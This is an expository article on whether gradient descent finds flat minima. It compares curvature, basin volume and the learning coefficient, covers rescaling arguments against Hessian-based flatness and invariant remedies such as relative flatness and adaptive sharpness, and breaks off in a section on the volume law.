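# Flatness, basin volume and the learning coefficient: which minima does gradient descent find?

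## The question and the ideas it needs

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the correct answers, combines the errors into a single number called the loss, and changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the weights. With two weights, it would be a surface over a plane, and its valleys would be the settings that fit the examples well. A large network has millions of weights or more, and its landscape has that many dimensions.

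A network is useful only if it generalises, that is, does well on new data from the same source. Large networks have many low-loss settings that don't generalise. Researchers have proposed three properties of a valley to explain why training usually ends in one where the network generalises: how little the loss curves at the bottom, how much volume the valley encloses, and how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerated loss goes down (the learning coefficient).

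### Equal fit, unequal predictions

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas deliberately produced good and bad solutions to the same problem. They trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. From random starting weights, plain training reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 84.8% on the test images. In other runs, they first made the network memorise random labels for altered copies of the training images, then trained it on the correct labels. These runs also reached 100% training accuracy but averaged 56.0% on the test images.

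Such failures are rare in practice. When Liu and colleagues added random crops and flips of the images and a penalty on large weights, the two starting points led to nearly the same test accuracy, 94.7% and 94.2%. Normal training somehow avoids the bad solutions that plain training can reach.

A geometric explanation of this has to establish two separate claims. The generalisation claim is that solutions with a certain property, such as low curvature, tend to predict well on new data. The selection claim is that the training algorithm tends to end at solutions with that property. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) treats these as distinct assumptions, but it calls the selection claim the "volume hypothesis", a name other work uses for the claim that good solutions fill most of the low-loss volume.

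Evidence that an algorithm finds flat minima is not evidence that those minima generalise. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) studied an algorithm that steps downhill on the largest loss within a set distance of the current weights. They proved that it quickly finds a flat minimum, but that this minimum can still do badly on new data. Their proof is for convex optimisation, where the loss landscape is a single bowl-like shape, so it shows that the second claim doesn't follow from the first but doesn't establish how flat minima generalise in neural networks.

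Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that whether flatness implies good generalisation in small neural networks depends on the architecture and the data. In some cases it provably does. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalised badly, and so did the solutions found by algorithms designed to find flat ones. In a third set of cases, some of the flattest solutions generalised badly but the algorithms still found solutions that generalised well, which means that something other than flatness affected which solutions they found.

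### Stochastic gradient descent and its noise

The selection claim is about an algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Computing it exactly takes a pass over all the data, so SGD estimates it from a small random batch $B$ and takes a short step the opposite way:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla \ell_i(w_k)$$

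Here $w_k$ is the list of weights after $k$ steps, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales each step. Minibatch noise is the difference between the batch's gradient and the gradient on all the data.

This noise varies from place to place. Suppose a model has one weight and two examples whose losses are $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $w=0$, but the gradients of the two examples there are $-2$ and $+2$, so a batch of one example always pushes the weight off the minimum. If the losses are instead $w^2$ and $3w^2$, $w=0$ minimizes both, so both gradients are zero there and so is the noise.

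Large networks can often fit every training example, which puts them near the second case. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) relies on this. Ordinary SGD stays put when started at a solution that fits the training data perfectly but generalises badly, because the gradient and the noise both vanish there. Randomly changing the labels during training keeps the noise from vanishing, and runs trained this way moved to solutions that generalise much better.

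Minibatch noise also varies with direction. If moving the weights in some direction changes no example's loss, every example's gradient has zero component in that direction, so minibatch sampling adds no noise along it.

### Three ways to describe a valley

The second derivative of a curve measures how sharply it bends. For a function of many weights, the matrix of all second derivatives is called the Hessian, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions. A minimum is degenerate if at least one eigenvalue is zero. ResNet18 has about eleven million weights, so its Hessian has more than a hundred trillion entries. Because the matrix is so large, researchers mostly work with summaries such as the largest eigenvalue or the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues).

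"Flatness" has no single definition. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) compares several, using a picture of a single valley. A volume measure of flatness is the width of the valley at a fixed height above its lowest point. A measure of sharpness is the height that the walls reach within a fixed width. Another measure is the curvature at the lowest point. The paper also shows that rescaling a network's weights can drastically change such measures without changing the function the network computes.

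One-dimensional curves are enough to show how curvature, volume and the learning coefficient differ. The half-width in this table is the distance from the minimum to the point where the loss reaches the tolerance.

| Loss | Curvature at the minimum | Half-width at tolerance 0.01 | At 0.0001 | At 0.000001 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | about 0.32 | 0.1 | about 0.03 | 1/4 |
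| $w^2/100$ | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1/2 |

At a tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss interval has a half-width of 0.01 for $w^2$ and 0.1 for $w^4$. When the tolerance is made a hundred times smaller, the half-widths fall to 0.001 and about 0.03, so the first interval shrinks by a factor of ten and the second by only about three. Curvature fully describes the $w^2$ valley, but it is zero for $w^4$ and can't be used to find how wide that valley is or how quickly it narrows. The rate of shrinkage describes both valleys. The interval's width scales as the tolerance to the power 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$, and these exponents are the learning coefficients of the two minima.

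The shallow bowl $w^2/100$ shows why volume and the learning coefficient are not interchangeable either. It is the widest of the three valleys at tolerance 0.01, ties with $w^4$ at 0.0001, and is narrower than $w^4$ at 0.000001. A claim about basin volume must therefore specify a tolerance. The learning coefficient doesn't require one because it describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero. But it ignores constant factors, so $w^2$ and $w^2/100$ have the same coefficient even though the interval for $w^2/100$ is always ten times as wide.

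Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the exponent to individual neural network solutions. They argue that a network's loss is not quadratic around its minima, so a curvature-based formula gives the wrong scaling law for the volume.

### Where the flat-minima idea came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the standard argument for this idea in *Flat Minima* (1997), having first published it in 1994. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings where the error stays roughly constant, so their definition is based on volume, not curvature. Their argument is about description length. If a weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, specifying it to within 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits, because that picks out one hundredth of the range. Specifying it to within 0.1 takes about 3.3 bits. The weights of a network in a wide valley can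 be specified less precisely, so the network has a shorter description. By the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor, models with short descriptions should generalise better.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then built an algorithm that looks for flat minima by penalising the precision the weights require. In one test, networks had to classify points from 200 noisy examples, a task on which no method could get the error rate below 9.27%. Ten networks with conventional training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit. Ten networks trained with the new algorithm from the same starting weights ended at most 0.25 points above it. This result supports the generalisation claim on a small problem, but it cannot support the selection claim because the training procedure had to be changed to get flat minima.

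Two decades later, a practical problem led to the selection claim. Large batches let engineers spread training over many processors, but the resulting networks generalised worse. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks twice, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training data. Both versions fitted the training data closely, but the small-batch networks did better on new data every time, by 0.2 percentage points in the easiest case and by more than five in the hardest.

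Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest relative rise in loss within a small box around the solution. For one network on CIFAR-10, sharpness was about 9 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training. The loss was steep in only a few directions, roughly 5% of the space. They suggested that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp valleys until they settle in one flat enough that the noise can't push them out.

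The measurements link batch size to sharpness and sharpness to test accuracy, but they do not isolate noise as the cause. The runs also used ADAM, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites later experiments that attributed the gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and eliminated it by adjusting that number. If so, large batches do not inevitably lead to poor solutions, and noise accounts for less of the gap.

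There is also evidence against the claim that flatter minima generalise better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports large-scale experiments in which standard aids to generalisation, such as penalties on large weights, often led to minima that count as sharper, and the resulting networks could generalise better.

### The posterior and Langevin dynamics

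The learning coefficient comes from Bayesian statistics, which has no training run at all. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings that expresses how plausible each one is before any data arrive. The data then reweight every setting by how well it fits, and the result is the posterior. If $L(w)$ is the average loss on $n$ examples (strictly, the average negative log-probability of the correct answers) and $\varphi(w)$ is the prior, then

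$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL(w)}$$

A valley's share of the posterior depends on both its depth and its width. If two valleys were equally deep and had the same prior density, but one was shaped like $w^2$ and the other like $w^4$, the $w^4$ valley would hold about ten times as much posterior mass with ten thousand examples, and about 32 times as much with a million. More data has the same effect as a tighter tolerance. This is the Bayesian reason to expect solutions with low learning coefficients. It does not account for the starting point of a search, which can affect the solution SGD finds, as Liu and colleagues showed with their two starting points.

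Langevin dynamics connects the two pictures. It is gradient descent with random noise of equal strength added in every direction at every step:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{s}{2}\nabla U(w_k) + \xi_k, \qquad U(w) = nL(w) - \log\varphi(w)$$

Here $s$ is the step size and $\xi_k$ is a fresh Gaussian random vector whose variance is $s$ in each coordinate. With small steps and a long enough run, the share of time the weights spend in a region approaches the region's posterior mass. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) keeps the added noise but estimates the gradient from a minibatch, which reduces the computation per step enough to make it practical for large networks.

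An SGLD step is much like an SGD step, but it adds noise whose known, uniform strength ties the long-run behaviour to the posterior. Plain SGD has only minibatch noise, which can fade when the model fits the data well and can be absent in some directions.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains why it matters to them which minimum gradient descent finds. Two networks can fit the same data by different internal mechanisms and then behave differently on inputs unlike the training data, and testing them on data similar to the training data would not reveal this difference.

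Some of these researchers read a network's structure from the posterior around its trained weights. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Murfet and colleagues use SGLD samples to calculate how each component of a language model would respond if a certain word became slightly more frequent in a given context. A key hypothesis is that the geometry of the loss landscape encodes internal structure. As a check, they removed the loss from the calculation, so that the samples came from a plain Gaussian cloud around the trained weights. The responses of the 32 components became very similar, so the shape of the loss had evidently provided information that the Gaussian cloud lacked.

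Other researchers track the learning coefficient during training. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark study of the samplers used to estimate it, reports that changes in the estimated value have coincided with qualitative changes in a model's behaviour. It also reports that researchers have used this approach on language models with up to 100 million weights.

All of these networks got their weights from SGD or a related optimizer, not from Bayesian sampling. This may be harmless when describing a finished network, because the sampler starts from the weights that training produced, but it matters a great deal for any claim about why training produced them. Levine calls the theory exact for Bayesian learning but "not directly" so for SGD, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) describe the relationship between the two as a long-standing open question in *Almost Bayesian*. A sceptic quoted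 in *My impression of singular learning theory* accepts that degenerate points dominate the low-loss volume in the limit of unlimited data, but sees no mechanism that would draw SGD towards them.

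## Mathematical evidence: why curvature depends on the choice of coordinates

How well a network does on new data depends only on the function it computes, so two weight settings that compute the same function generalise equally well. A property that determines generalisation must therefore have the same value at both, but curvature can differ between them. Dinh and colleagues proved this for a widely used class of networks, and a network with two weights is enough to show why.

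### The smallest example

Take a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then multiplies the result by $w_2$. It has one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is the squared error:

$$L(w_1,w_2) = (w_1w_2-1)^2$$

Keep both weights positive. The loss is zero wherever $w_1w_2=1$, which is a curve through (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). Every point on the curve computes the same function, because the output for any input $x$ is $w_1w_2x=x$. The Hessian on the curve is

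$$H = 2\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1\\ 1 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix}$$

and its trace is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. That comes to 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.01 to $w_2$ at (1, 1) moves the output to 1.01 and raises the loss to 0.0001. The same change at (10, 0.1) moves the output to 1.1 and raises the loss to 0.01, a hundred times as much.

At both points, one eigenvalue is zero because moving along the curve leaves the loss at zero. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it is zero too. In two dimensions, the usual formula for the size of a quadratic bowl gives $2\pi\varepsilon/\sqrt{\det H}$ for the area where the loss stays within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, which is infinite here. The true area between $w_1=0.1$ and $w_1=10$ is finite, about $9.2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The formula also makes the area proportional to $\varepsilon$, when it is actually proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

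Large networks have the same problem. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, estimated that at least 96% of the Hessian's eigenvalues are at or near zero for VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 16 million weights, on CIFAR-10.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

Dinh and colleagues worked with networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. This means that multiplying all the weights in one layer by $\alpha$ and dividing all the weights in the next layer by $\alpha$ leaves the network's function unchanged:

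$$T_\alpha:(\theta_1,\theta_2)\mapsto(\alpha\theta_1,\ \alpha^{-1}\theta_2)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two layers. In the two-weight example, $T_{10}$ takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1).

The paper applies this transformation to several measures of flatness, including the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace. Rescaling divides the curvatures within the first layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies those within the second layer by $\alpha^2$. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, at least one weight has positive curvature, and a suitable $\alpha$ makes that curvature as large as desired. For any bound, every such minimum therefore has an equivalent whose largest eigenvalue exceeds it. The trace exceeds it too, because no eigenvalue is negative at a minimum.

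Rescaling can't always make a minimum flatter, though. In the example, the lowest trace on the curve is 4, at (1, 1), where the two weights are equal. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) claims that function-preserving changes can make the trace arbitrarily small as well as arbitrarily large, but for this loss they can't make it arbitrarily small.

Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can sharpen many directions at once in deeper networks. This matters because a valley that is steep in only a few directions could still be called wide. If the Hessian has $r$ nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has $n_{\min}$ weights, rescaling can push at least $r-n_{\min}$ eigenvalues above any bound. With 500 nonzero eigenvalues and 100 weights in the smallest layer, rescaling can make at least 400 directions steep.

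### Worst-case rise and volume

Dinh and colleagues define the worst-case rise in loss near a minimum as

$$\frac{\max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le\varepsilon}\,\bigl(L(\theta')-L(\theta)\bigr)}{1+L(\theta)}$$

where the maximum covers every weight setting within distance $\varepsilon$ of the solution. For small $\varepsilon$ this is roughly $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the largest Hessian eigenvalue, divided by $1+L(\theta)$.

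Rescaling can shrink the first layer until all its weights are within $\varepsilon$ of zero. The neighbourhood then contains a network whose first layer is exactly zero, which gives the same output for every input. The worst-case rise in loss is therefore at least the difference in loss between the best constant output and the solution. In the two-weight example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst-case rise is about 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 1 at (10, 0.1).

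Keskar and colleagues originally measured sharpness in a box instead of a ball. Each weight $w_i$ may move by up to $\varepsilon(|w_i|+1)$, according to Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018) in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*. Larger weights may move further, which offsets part of the rescaling. But the "+1" lets even a tiny weight move by $\varepsilon$, so shrinking a layer can still bring the point where all its weights are zero inside the box. Keskar and colleagues also measured sharpness within randomly chosen lower-dimensional slices of the weight space, and Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for that version by rescaling ReLU layers.

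Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within $\varepsilon$ of its value at the minimum. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is all zeros, so it cannot distinguish between these minima.

The proof starts with a small box of low-loss weight settings around the minimum. Rescaling maps this box to a copy with the same losses, and intermediate values of $\alpha$ connect the two. If the layers have $n_1$ and $n_2$ weights, the copy's volume is $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$ times the original's. When the layers are unequal in size, a suitable $\alpha$ makes that factor as large as desired. When they are equal, every copy has the same volume, and we can choose infinitely many copies that don't overlap.

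The two layers in the two-weight example are the same size. The low-loss strip gets thinner as $w_1$ grows, but it covers the same area between $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 = 10$ as between 10 and 100, about $4.6\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Every further tenfold increase in $w_1$ adds the same area again, so the total area is infinite.

So equivalent solutions have different curvatures, and every solution has infinite volume if the weights are unrestricted. Restricting the weights to a bounded region makes the volume finite, as does weighting it by a prior, because a prior's total probability is one. The result then depends on the chosen region or prior as well as on the loss.

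### Changing the coordinates themselves

Rescaling moves the solution to another point in the same weight space. Dinh and colleagues also make a separate argument in which the solution stays put and the coordinates change. Suppose new coordinates $\eta$ describe the old weights through $\theta=g(\eta)$, and let $J$ be the matrix of first derivatives of $g$. At a minimum, where the gradient is zero, the Hessian in the new coordinates is

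$$H_\eta = J^{\mathsf T} H_\theta J$$

The matrix $J$ can differ from one minimum to another, so a change of coordinates can change which minima are flatter. For example, suppose a loss with one weight has two minima more than 1 apart, both with curvature 2. A new coordinate could stretch distances fivefold within 0.1 of the first minimum, compress the range from 0.1 to 1 to make room, and leave everything further away unchanged. The first minimum's curvature would fall to 2/25, or 0.08, while the second's would stay at 2. Dinh and colleagues use a construction of this kind to change the relative flatness of any finite number of minima.

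Engineers also change coordinates in practice, for example through weight normalisation, which writes a weight vector as $w=s\,v/\|v\|$, so that $s$ sets its length and $v$ sets its direction. Doubling $v$ leaves $w$ unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to $v$ by four. Rescaling $v$ can therefore make any minimum arbitrarily flat or sharp with respect to $v$. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the learning coefficient unchanged because it multiplies small volumes near a solution by a bounded factor.

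This argument is weaker against the selection claim, that training tends to end at flat minima. A gradient step in $\eta$ is generally not the same as a gradient step in $\theta$, so changing the coordinates changes the algorithm. Anyone studying which solutions SGD finds therefore has a reason to use the coordinates in which it runs.

### What the objection proves and what it leaves open

Suppose network A has a lower Hessian trace than network B and generalises better. Rescaling A's weights can raise its trace above B's without changing its predictions, so A still generalises better. A lower trace therefore does not always mean better generalisation. The same argument applies to the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the worst-case rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum, so none of these raw curvature measures can determine generalisation by itself.

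But SGD didn't produce the rescaled A. The solutions that training reaches could be a small, orderly subset of all solutions, in which flatter ones do generalise better. Dinh and colleagues accept the empirical observation that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. Their theorems cover all minima and don't establish how often training reaches the badly rescaled ones. That depends partly on whether SGD favours some rescaled versions of a solution over others.

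Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tried the rescaling on real networks. They trained LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 nine times for each combination of four kinds of starting weights and four batch sizes, then rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25. Every network computed the same function after rescaling, but measures based only on the Hessian now correlated very weakly with generalisation error. This confirms that the problem is serious when weight scales vary a lot, although the experimenters introduced that variation after training.

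### Gradients change too

Granziol replies that rescaling changes gradients as much as it changes Hessians, yet gradient descent works. He concludes that dependence on coordinates is not a strong argument against using the Hessian in practice, where the parameterisation stays fixed throughout training.

The two-weight loss shows that he is right about the gradient. At (1, 1.1) the output is 1.1, the loss is 0.01 and the gradient is (0.22, 0.20). The equivalent point (10, 0.11) has the same loss, but its gradient is (0.022, 2.0), which is nearly seven times as long and points almost entirely along $w_2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step from the first point reduces the loss to about 0.003, while one step from the second raises it to about 3.6.

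The dependence of curvature on coordinates supports the selection claim. Two networks that compute the same function can respond very differently to the same training step, and the curvature in the coordinates used for training helps determine which steps are stable. Full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), where the curvature makes each step overshoot by more than the last.

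The comparison with the gradient supports the generalisation claim much less. Gradient descent uses the gradient only to find a lower loss, and equivalent points have the same loss. Explaining generalisation by curvature requires claiming that the Hessian predicts test accuracy, whereas nobody has to claim this about the gradient's length. The comparison also fails at the minimum itself, where Dinh and colleagues' formulas show that rescaling leaves the zero gradient at zero but changes a nonzero Hessian.

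Granziol also rejects a Bayesian solution to this problem. Smith and Le argued that sharpness depends on the coordinates but that the Bayesian evidence, the total posterior weight before normalisation, does not. They approximated the evidence using the Hessian's eigenvalues, each divided by the strength of a penalty on large weights. Granziol objects that training normally keeps this penalty fixed, so rescaling the weights changes the approximation as well. The exact evidence is invariant if the prior changes along with the coordinates, but this invariance doesn't cover rescaling the weights while the prior stays fixed.

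### Measures that cancel the rescaling

A more direct response is to repair the definition. Petzka and colleagues' 2019 measure multiplies the curvature of a layer by the squared size of its weights:

$$\kappa_l = \|w_l\|^2\,\operatorname{Tr}(H_l)$$

Here $w_l$ is the list of weights in layer $l$ and $H_l$ is the part of the Hessian for those weights. Suppose rescaling multiplies $w_l$ by $\lambda$ and another layer compensates. A given change to the new weights then has the effect that a change $\lambda$ times smaller had before, so the second derivatives shrink by $\lambda^2$. The two factors cancel:

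$$\|\lambda w_l\|^2\,\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\frac{H_l}{\lambda^2}\right)=\|w_l\|^2\,\operatorname{Tr}(H_l)$$

For the first weight in the two-weight example, this gives $w_1^2\times 2w_2^2=2$ everywhere on the solution curve.

The cancellation works only if the whole layer changes by the same factor. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron's incoming weights can be multiplied by a different factor, with its outgoing weights divided by the same factor. For example, suppose two neurons have incoming weights $u_1,u_2$, outgoing weights $v_1,v_2$ and the loss $(u_1v_1+u_2v_2-2)^2$. With all four weights at 1, the measure for the incoming layer is $2\times4=8$. Changing only the first neuron, to $u_1=10$ and $v_1=0.1$, leaves the function unchanged but raises the measure to $101\times2.02$, or about 204.

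Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, fixed most of this with a finer formula:

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\operatorname{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

Here $w_s$ is the list of weights coming into neuron $s$ of the chosen layer, and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives that involve one weight from $w_s$ and one from $w_{s'}$. Each pair of neurons now has its own product, so the factors cancel even when they differ between neurons. The incoming layer in the example scores 8 before and after the change.

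The one remaining exception is when the formula is applied to the outgoing weights instead. Rescaling the first neuron then changes the features that this layer receives, and the score again rises from 8 to about 204. Petzka and colleagues fix this by first standardising each feature by its spread over the training examples.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, keep the idea of a worst-case rise but let the neighbourhood scale with the weights. Their adaptive sharpness is

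$$\max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|\le\rho}\bigl(L(w+\epsilon)-L(w)\bigr),\qquad T_w=\operatorname{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_k|)$$

Each change $\epsilon_i$ is measured as a fraction of the weight $w_i$, so a weight ten times larger may move ten times as far. The table compares these measures at the two equivalent points, using neighbourhoods of size 0.1 throughout. The box row leaves out the factor of 100 in Keskar and colleagues' definition.

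| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 4 | 200.02 |
| Largest rise within a fixed distance | 0.021 | 1.00 |
| Largest rise in Keskar and colleagues' box | 0.19 | 1.77 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| $\|w_1\|^2$ times the curvature in $w_1$ | 2 | 2 |

Kwon and colleagues describe Keskar and colleagues' measure as a special case of adaptive sharpness, which would be true without the "+1". With the "+1", the measure's values at the two points differ by a factor of about nine. Kwon and colleagues' implementation adds a small constant to each $|w_i|$ for numerical stability, so the sharpness it computes is only approximately invariant when some weights are close to zero.

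### Symmetries beyond rescaling

Even after rescaling is cancelled out, there are other ways to change the weights without changing the function. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers that compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors by taking their dot products. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how an invertible matrix can transform the queries while a matching inverse transforms the keys, leaving the dot products unchanged. If these vectors have 64 entries, the matrix has 4,096 adjustable numbers, compared with 64 for rescaling each entry separately.

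Adaptive sharpness is not invariant under all of these changes. Suppose a query and a key each have two weights, all equal to 1, so their dot product is 2, and the loss is the squared difference between this product and 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into $(\sqrt2,0)$ and leaves the product at 2. But with $\rho=0.1$, adaptive sharpness rises from 0.042 to 0.086, because the zero weights cannot move and the entire allowed change goes to the other two.

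A more general remedy is to treat all weight settings that compute the same function as a single point, a construction called a quotient. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to distinguish degeneracy caused by redundant weights from degeneracy in the predictor itself. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers need quotient-based measures of sharpness.

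*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* instead uses the Fisher information to measure the distance between weight settings by how much the predictions change. It claims to prove that the resulting sharpness is invariant under function-preserving changes. Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out that metrics of this kind assign zero length to a curve of equivalent networks, because moving along it changes no predictions. The matrix that defines the metric then has no inverse, so a formula that needs the inverse fails unless the redundant directions are removed first.

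An approximation to a flatness measure can depend on the choice of coordinates even when the exact measure doesn't. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines an upper bound on relative flatness for the last layer of a classifier, which takes less computation than the exact value. The classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the predictions. It doesn't change the exact relative flatness either, but it can change the upper bound, which contains the squared size of the weights as a factor. With three classes, one feature and weights 1, 0 and −1, that factor is 2. Adding 10 to each weight raises it to 302. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights before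 computing the bound removes this dependence.

The distinction matters for experiments that use the bound during training. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) describes networks trained to avoid relatively flat solutions and concludes that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation. Opazo shows that penalties based on the uncorrected bound can push two equivalent networks towards different functions. In 45 paired tests, one training step was enough to make the networks' functions differ when the shift was large, while networks trained with the corrected bound stayed aligned. An effect of the uncorrected penalty on generalisation could therefore come partly from the choice between equivalent sets of weights rather than from flatness.

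### Why invariance is not enough

An invariant measure gives equivalent networks the same score, but it can still rank different networks misleadingly. Granziol's main objection to Hessian measures is an example of this problem. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once a network classifies an example correctly, increasing its weights can make it more confident and flatten the loss without changing its decision.

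With one weight $w$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$, the curvature is about 0.0066 at $w=5$ and 0.000045 at $w=10$. The curvature multiplied by $w^2$ still falls, from about 0.17 to 0.0045. The networks at these two weights assign the same class with different confidence, so they compute different functions and rescaling invariance doesn't apply to them.

Granziol found the expected pattern in logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, trained on images of handwritten digits. Adding a penalty on large weights raised validation accuracy from 93.48% to 94.08% and the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 12.26 to 15.84. The loss has only one basin, so the difference can't come from training having found another one.

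The usual explanation for why flatness should affect performance on new data assumes that the test loss is the training loss shifted sideways. Such a shift raises the loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that nothing justifies this assumption in general. If the test loss differs from the training loss in some other way, the flat minimum can have the larger gap between the two.

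Petzka and colleagues' 2020 paper links relative flatness to performance on new data under explicit conditions. A layer multiplies its weights by the features it receives, so changing the weights by a certain proportion has the same effect as changing the features by that proportion. At a minimum, if random feature changes of relative size $\delta$ don't alter the correct labels, they raise the average loss by about $\delta^2\kappa/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the relative flatness score. When $\kappa$ is low, small changes in the features therefore raise the loss only slightly. For this to determine performance on new data, the training examples must also represent the data well.

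Experiments on artificial data tested the condition by varying the distance between two classes. When the classes were well separated, small changes in the features rarely altered the correct label, and relative flatness correlated with the gap between training and test performance. When the labels changed over short distances, the correlation disappeared. The cancellation doesn't show whether invariant measures predict test error in ordinary trained networks, which has to be tested empirically.

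## Mathematical evidence: what the learning coefficient measures

Petzka, Kwon and their colleagues still used curvature but corrected it for the size of the weights. The learning coefficient measures only how fast the low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance falls, and doesn't depend on the size of the curvature. Most changes of coordinates therefore don't affect it, but it also doesn't capture some differences between solutions that matter for training.

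### The volume law

Fix a small ball around a minimum $w^*$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weight settings in the ball whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number, at least 1, and $c$ is a positive constant. When $m=1$, the logarithmic factor equals 1, and making the tolerance a hundred times smaller divides the volume by $100^\lambda$. When $m$ is larger, the volume shrinks slightly more slowly.

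If the curvature is positive in every direction, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid. The length of each axis is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so with $d$ weights the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$ and $\lambda=d/2$. Degenerate minima have a lower $\lambda$.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, connect the exponent to the description lengths that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used. Halving an already small tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits to the description. For a nondegenerate minimum with a million weights, each halving adds about 500,000 bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) concludes that a model with $\lambda$ below $d/2$ can be much more compressible than you would expect from its number of weights.

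### Four losses in two dimensions

The areas below are for the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. A differently shaped region would change $c$ but not $\lambda$.

For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. For $w_1^2$, the second weight doesn't affect the loss, so the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ and length 2. Its area is $4\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$.

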